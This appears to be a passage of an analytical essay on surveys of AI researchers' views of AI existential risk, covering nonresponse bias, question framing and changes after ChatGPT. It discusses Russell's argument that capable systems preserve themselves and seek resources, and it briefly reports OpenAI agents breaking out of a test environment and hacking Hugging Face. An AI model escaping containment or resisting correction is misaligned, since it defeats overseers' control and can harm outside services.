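Different people answered each version, and chance could explain the four-point gap between the first two. But if the estimates had been consistent, the gap would have gone in the other direction. Perhaps a disaster seems more likely when the question names a way it could happen. Also, when people answer in round numbers, a small difference in their answers can change the median a lot. The first version had a median of 5 percent and the second 10, although the answers were distributed in nearly the same way.

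Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger's team that found a far larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower if they saw the odds of some rare events beforehand, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers reacted the same way, a median of 5 percent would mean little. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Katja Grace doubts that they would, because someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Nobody appears to have tried the experiment on AI researchers, though the next survey could easily include it.

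Estimates also depend on what people are asked to assume. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median was 2 percent if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. The AI Impacts question does not specify how fast AI progresses, so two researchers may give different answers only because they expect AI to develop at different speeds.

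### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers argue that the 2023 survey was biased toward alarm. Some of the criticism concerns AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism that regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each to make the sample more representative.

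Funders may still influence which questions researchers ask. The same is true of the UCL survey, which was part of a publicly funded project called Public Voices in AI (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Visions, values, voices*, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Each team asked the kind of question that suited its interests, which is a good reason to read the two surveys together.

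Other critics object to how the questions are framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

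Van Erven's objection is sound if the aim is to learn what researchers think of the core risk case, since a probability alone does not show the reasoning behind it. Grace concedes in the *FAQ* that it is unclear which outcomes people have in mind. But she replied to Scientific American that it is worth at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers believe in an existential risk. The survey also included questions about everyday risks such as misinformation, which half the respondents answered before they saw any mention of extinction.

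The most serious criticism is that people worried about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". But the invitation also linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers, so recipients could have found out more. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15 percent) left without answering anything. Among those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

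Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents:

- people working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents;
- women were 66 percent as common;
- researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average;
- researchers in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

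The result for citations supports the suspicion of Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that busy senior people would be missing from the survey. She ignored her own invitation. Their absence may not have changed the results much, because 59 percent of respondents with at least 1,000 citations put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, almost the same share as in the whole sample. But among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, the share was 48 percent.

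This comparison covers only careers and demographics, so it can't show whether nonrespondents held different opinions. Grace's best evidence on that is the 5 percent median among people who had given the subject little thought, since they are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI. This is good evidence against the suspicion that people concerned about AI inflated the result, but it is weaker on the opposite problem, that convinced skeptics like Dietterich didn't take part.

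In 2024 AI Impacts asked nonrespondents why they had declined. Only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned, among other reasons, wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace writes that, based on this tiny poll, about 10 percent of nonrespondents could have declined because of their opinions, but she thinks that unlikely. If 10 percent did, if all of them put the risk below 5 percent, and if the other nonrespondents resemble the people who answered, the share of researchers who see at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58 to 53 percent. The median would still be 5 percent. It would drop below that if people who declined for this reason made up more than about 16 percent of nonrespondents, and 12 replies are far too few to rule that out.

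Grace, in turn, criticizes the UCL survey for its low response rate and for not reporting any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. Of the people emailed, 5 percent finished the UCL survey and 13 percent finished the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

### How far nonresponse could mislead

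We can calculate the most that nonresponse could distort a result. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 answered. About 70 of them (63 percent) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. If all 979 people who did not answer knew the concept, about 6 percent of everyone invited (70 of 1,090) would be unfamiliar with it. If none of the 979 knew it, about 96 percent (1,049 of 1,090) would be. The same calculation works for the two larger surveys.

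| Result | Invited | Answered | Share of those who answered | Lowest possible share of those invited | Highest possible share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field: at most heard of instrumental convergence | 1,090 | 111 | 63% | 6% | 96% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 18,459 | 2,704 | 58% | 8% | 94% |
| UCL: named existential risk | 99,516 | 3,718 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 96% |

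The range between the lowest and highest values is as wide as the share of people who did not answer. A bigger survey does not narrow it unless a larger proportion of people reply. The UCL team had 33 times as many answers as Field, but its range is slightly wider.

The extremes are not believable, because they require everyone who ignored an email to be alike. A more realistic approach is to ask how much knowing the concept could have affected people's willingness to reply. If people who knew it were twice as likely to answer Field as people who did not, they would make up

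0.37 / (0.37 + 2 × 0.63) ≈ 23 percent

of everyone invited, leaving 77 percent unfamiliar. If they were half as likely to answer, 46 percent would be unfamiliar. A range of 46 to 77 percent is still wide, and the small sample adds further uncertainty, but it is much more informative than 6 to 96.

Whether a factor of two is generous enough is a matter of judgment. In the AI Impacts comparison, every group was at least 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Interest in the subject could affect who responds more than gender or type of job does, especially if people know the subject in advance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case. Even before the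 talk, its median answer was ten times that of AI researchers on nearly the same question.

The most direct remedy is to persuade some nonrespondents to answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, randomly picked 28 people who had ignored their survey about when human-level AI would arrive, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three did, and all three expected it sooner than the average for their group. But people who agree to a personal request are probably not the ones who refuse on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, had told the organizers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. If this brought in many more respondents and their answers matched everyone else's, there would be less reason to worry about those still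 missing.

### People the samples leave out

Even if everyone replied, these surveys would not cover everyone who builds AI. AI Impacts invites people with recent papers at six conferences and journals, which leaves out engineers who train or deploy models at companies but never publish. Mitchell pointed out that the six venues also don't include the main conferences on AI ethics. The UCL team used arXiv partly because researchers at companies post there, but only 23 percent of its respondents worked in industry or government. In Field's sample, 16 percent were from industry.

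Among researchers who publish, views seem to differ little by type of employer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, university and industry researchers both gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment, and the UCL team found that similar shares of both groups named existential risk. Engineers who do not publish may think differently, since they work more with products and less with research literature, but neither survey can show this.

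The surveys also cover researchers in China poorly. They made up 8 percent of the UCL respondents who gave a country, and the questionnaire was available only in English. AI Impacts groups people by the region of their first degree, and those who studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk. But "Asia" combines China with India and many other countries, and the group includes people who have since moved abroad.

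Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The students were most concerned about surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. They were not working AI researchers, and their ranking of existential risk is not comparable with its 16th place in the UCL survey because they were given a list of risks to rate.

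## What changed after 2022

Question wording and the choice of respondents can each shift a survey's results by many points, so comparing unrelated surveys is a poor way to measure change over time. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is more useful because AI Impacts has asked successive samples of conference authors nearly the same questions. Between its 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI in the spring of 2023 made AI risk a public subject.

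Between those two rounds, researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner, but they did not become more worried about it. Most of the measured rise in concern had come earlier, between 2016 and 2022. None of the main surveys of machine learning researchers asked the same question about familiarity with the arguments both before and after 2022, so any growth in familiarity has to be inferred.

### Three rounds of the same survey

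The 2022 round ran from June 12 to August 3. AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 17 percent took part. The 2023 round ran from October 5 to 24. AI Impacts invited authors from those two conferences and four other venues, and 15 percent took part. The table combines results that Grace and colleagues report for these rounds and for 2016.

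| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | Not given | 14% | 9% |
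| Share who put an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more | Not given | 48% | 38% |
| Share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Share who attributed concern about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings | Not given | 59% | 55% |

Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so many of these figures come from far fewer people than the number in the top row. The 2016 figure for safety research, for example, comes from 167 people.

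The wider choice of venues in 2023 probably made little difference, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the others. Critics quoted by Scientific American object to how the survey frames its questions, but framing that stays the same should distort changes between rounds less than it distorts the results of any one round.

AI Impacts held a fourth round in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results "should be out soon". The comparison Grace and colleagues published that October stops at 2023.

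### Russell's version of the argument

In all three rounds, AI Impacts showed some respondents a short passage from Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", one of the texts in Field's reading experiment. Russell writes that the main worry about highly advanced AI is its ability to make good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He argues that this ability could be a problem because the system's goals may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. His second reason is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to gain resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

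Russell also argues that when an outcome depends on *n* variables but the objective includes only *k* of them, the system will often push the rest to extreme values. For instance, a delivery system told only to minimize travel time would increase noise, fuel use or danger to pedestrians by any amount to save a second. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

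Respondents then answered three questions about the problem. AI Impacts gives the shares for 2023, when about 1,300 people answered each one.

| Question | Highest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Among the most important in the field: 13% | Very important: 41% | Moderately important: 32% | Not important: 9% | Not a real problem: 5% |
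| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much harder: 21% | Harder: 36% | As hard: 30% | Easier: 10% | Much easier: 3% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much more: 9% | More: 22% | As valuable: 39% | Less: 22% | Much less: 8% |

Grace and colleagues report that the answers in 2022 followed the same pattern, and that respondents in both years rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 had. The change had therefore happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

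This is the most useful item in the series for judging how researchers respond to the core risk case. Russell's second reason is instrumental convergence stated in plain language, so researchers could answer without knowing the term.

Still, the answers do not show that 54 percent accept the argument. AI Impacts asked whether the problem was important, and a person can think a problem important without thinking it likely to arise. The passage also makes two claims, so a researcher who has often seen programs exploit a badly written objective might choose "very important" for that reason alone and doubt that any system will try to preserve itself.

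Answers to another 2023 question suggest that many respondents did have such doubts. AI Impacts listed 11 traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have each one in 2043. Only one trait, "take actions to attain power", had a median answer below 50 percent. This is consistent with calling Russell's problem important, since a 30 percent chance of power-seeking machines within 20 years would be serious. But respondents evidently found this step of the argument less convincing than the idea that AI systems will have unintended faults. AI Impacts did not ask the question in 2022, so the answers cannot show a change.

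Respondents were evenly divided on whether the problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI (31 percent) or less valuable (30 percent), though 57 percent thought it was harder. The people Gates interviewed had responded similarly, often accepting the alignment argument without wanting to do anything about it.

### The priority of safety research

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The share who answered "more" or "much more" rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022. (Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 figure as 47 percent, which makes little difference here.) The samples were small, but the 95 percent range for the increase is about 10 to 28 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

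Zhang and colleagues found 68 percent support in 2019 using a new definition of safety research. AI Impacts found the same share in 2022 with its original definition, so the increase in support between 2016 and 2022 does not depend on the new definition. The new definition may still have raised the 2019 figure, in which case some of the real change came between 2019 and 2022.

In 2023 the share was 70 percent. The 95 percent range for the change since 2022 is from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8, so a year of headlines about AI risk had no detectable effect on this answer. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example of safety research, measuring and reducing bias in AI models, but they answered almost the same as the other half.

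The share answering "more" can stay steady even when opinion changes, because the question is about priority relative to the present. If society spent more on safety in 2023 than in 2022, people who still answered "more" were asking for a higher level than before.

### Estimates of the risk before and after ChatGPT

Researchers' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive moved earlier after 2022. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. They also brought forward their forecasts for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay.

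Researchers' estimates of the danger did not also rise, though they should have if researchers had been calm mainly because advanced AI seemed far off. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent fell by 10 points. Chance would rarely produce a fall that large in samples of 559 and 2,704 people.

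Dropout might explain part of the fall. Only 73 percent of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95 percent in 2023. If the people who left early in 2022 were less worried than those who stayed, the 2022 figures would be too high. But 179 of the 738 people who started did not answer this question, and dropout could explain the whole fall only if no more than about 12 of them (7 percent) would have given 10 percent or more, compared with 48 percent of the people who did answer.

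On average, researchers also gave slightly lower probabilities to extremely good outcomes, so the fall for extremely bad outcomes does not necessarily mean that they felt reassured. A year of using ChatGPT may have made advanced AI seem more like an ordinary technology, with ordinary benefits and harms, but the survey did not collect respondents' reasons for their views.

Over a longer period, researchers' optimism fell more than their fear grew. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both years, although Zhang and colleagues found 2 percent in 2019. Because people round their answers, the difference between 2 and 5 percent may not reflect much change in opinion.

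The choice of average matters as much as the year. On the question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the 2023 median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. If nine people answer 5 percent and one answers 100 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14.5 percent. A journalist who compared one year's median with another year's mean could report that the risk had tripled when nobody had changed their mind. AI Impacts also asked this question in 2022, but only 149 people answered, too few to reveal a modest change.

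Respondents gave these answers in October 2023, and some of the beliefs behind them are out of date. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. By the summer of 2026, Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee, was citing "frontier math breakthroughs" by AI as a reason for concern about the pace of progress.

### Language researchers before ChatGPT

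Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its respondents had published at conferences on computational linguistics. They were asked about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and that produced ChatGPT, and about AI more broadly. According to Grace and colleagues, 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

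The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of the researchers the survey was meant to cover. The 36 percent figure has a margin of error of 5 points, which doesn't account for any bias from who chose to reply. Still, the result fits Gates's interviews earlier that year, in which language researchers were the least likely of the larger groups to accept the alignment argument.

The statement is closer to the core case for AI risk than a general question about harm from AI, because it concerns harm caused by the systems' own decisions. A person who feared only that a dictator would use AI might disagree with it. But a respondent could agree while thinking of an early-warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, a failure that involves no unintended goals or resistance to correction.

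In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The difference between that figure and the 36 percent is more likely to come from the questions than from ChatGPT changing researchers' minds. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe might well not call it "plausible". In 2022, months before ChatGPT, nearly half of AI Impacts' respondents already gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Asking language researchers about the same statement again, in the same words, would be a much better test of whether their views had changed.

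Other surveys have no earlier version to compare with, so they can't show whether opinions changed after 2022. In 2023, for example, the Generation Lab, a polling company, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues report that 72 percent were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17 percent were somewhat or extremely pessimistic.

### Public letters and warnings

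Many researchers who never read a paper on AI safety must have come across the subject in the news after 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were among those who signed it.

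*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, appeared on July 28. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 a day later. They warn that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities may grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that process. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

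The signatories had various reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, cited AI agents' ability to find and exploit flaws in real software. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought an American-led effort was essential to "the liberties of the free world". Only some of these reasons concern machines that resist correction. The statement does not explain why a system might escape control, so a researcher could sincerely sign it without having thought about instrumental convergence.

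On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Coxon accused the industry of failing to grasp the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). The news went to the top of the *Wall Street Journal* homepage and led dozens of politicians to call for new rules (Thompson, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, 2026).

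Other well-known figures also expressed concern. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

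Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, came closest to the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. In an essay covered in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he imagined agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

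Such warnings are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Christiano had worked on the problem for a decade, so his statement shows that someone who already knew the arguments had become more alarmed. Coxon's resignation is only one person's decision, but it is more informative because Coxon worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) rather than on safety.

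Even the July statement covers only a small part of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues counted 165,226 authors of AI papers posted over about four years. If all 1,171 signatories had been among them, they would have made up 0.7 percent of the total. The list of names does not show why other people did not sign. Some may never have heard of the statement. Others may have known the arguments well and rejected them, accepted them but opposed government involvement, or worried about their jobs.

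Whether researchers sign a statement can also depend as much on the policy as on the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) presents a statement from November that criticizes Anthropic for trying to build AI that can improve itself. A researcher who shared the fear but thought the criticism unfair would have had good reason not to sign.

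### The November 2026 survey

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This seems to show that concern had spread well beyond the people who sign open letters.

The nearest earlier result comes from AI Impacts. In 2023, it asked 675 people which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

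- 5 percent chose "much slower";
- 30 percent chose "somewhat slower";
- 27 percent chose the current speed;
- 23 percent chose "somewhat faster";
- 16 percent chose "much faster".

About 35 percent thus preferred slower progress and 38 percent faster. Tech Brew (2025) covered another survey of AI researchers, in which about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent supported it. In date order, the three results seem to show researchers steadily turning against fast development.

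The 2023 and 2026 questions differ too much for the answers to show whether researchers changed their minds. A cancer researcher who uses AI to study proteins might want AI progress in general to go faster but want the race to build ever more powerful general systems to slow down. She would have been counted as favoring faster progress in 2023 and slower progress in 2026 without changing her mind. People who object to developing AI "as quickly as possible" may also be content with the present pace. The 2023 question also told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, which removes the common worry that a cautious country or company would fall behind.

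The summary of the 2026 result omits how many people were questioned, how the organizers chose them, how many refused and the exact wording, any of which could matter a great deal. A sample from the leading AI companies would differ from one of conference authors, and a survey sent just after the September warnings might have recorded a short-lived reaction. Unless the survey asked whether respondents had encountered the arguments, the result also could not show whether researchers had learned the core risk case or wanted a slowdown for other reasons, such as concern about jobs or cyberattacks.

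Even so, a majority in favor of slowing or stopping would be a striking result if the sample was sound. It would fit the July statement and that year's incidents, which gave researchers the examples from real systems that many of Gates's interviewees had asked for in 2022. Repeating AI Impacts' 2023 question word for word would be the best way to check the result.

### Whether more researchers know the arguments

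More researchers had probably heard of the arguments in 2026 than in 2022, after so much publicity, though publicity mostly spreads the conclusion rather than the reasoning behind it. A researcher who read an article about Coxon's resignation learned that some colleagues fear a catastrophe, but may well not have learned why a machine might resist being switched off.

AI Impacts came closest to measuring exposure when it asked respondents how much they had previously thought about smarter-than-human machines. In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release and after both public letters, 10 percent answered "a great deal". Grace and colleagues report this figure only for 2023, so it does not show whether the share had grown.

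Separate studies do not reliably show how awareness of AI safety changed over time. The share of researchers with at least some awareness was 97 percent in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 76 percent in Gates's interviews and 54 percent among those who took a call from Arkose after an unsolicited email. Read as a trend, these figures would implausibly mean that awareness fell sharply while AI safety was becoming front-page news.

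Comparing Gates with Field raises the same problem, though the result looks more believable. In early 2022, 41 percent of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, published in 2025, 67 percent said they knew at least a little about the AI alignment problem, which suggests a rise of 26 percentage points. But only 47 percent said they knew at least a fair amount about it, and using that figure would reduce the rise to 6 points. Using Field's best-known figure, the 21 percent who knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, would give a fall of 20 points.

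The first comparison is the fairest, and if anything it understates the difference. Gates counted everyone who had heard of the term, while Field's 67 percent leaves out those who had only heard of it. Both samples also included people who were bound to know the term, namely five researchers whom Gates interviewed on recommendation and seven safety researchers in Field's sample. If all 12 knew it, the figures without them would be about 37 and 64 percent.

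That gap may reflect a real increase in awareness, but other explanations are just as plausible. People who knew the term may have been more willing to answer Field's questionnaire. If they were three times as likely to answer as people who didn't know it, and the two samples were otherwise alike, that would account for the whole gap. The settings also differed, and it is easier to tick "Know a little" on a form than to tell an interviewer you know a term when they may ask what it means.

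The meaning of "alignment" had also changed. After ChatGPT, developers widely used the word for the routine work of training a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid offensive replies. A researcher who did that work every day could tell Field that they knew the alignment problem well without ever having considered whether a system might resist correction. Recognition of the term could therefore have risen a great deal while knowledge of the core case for AI risk stayed the same.

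Only about 91 people from the conference sample answered Gates's question in 2022, which limits what repeating it with a new sample could show. Even if 1,000 researchers answered it today in the same kind of interview, the comparison could reliably detect only a rise of about 15 percentage points or more.
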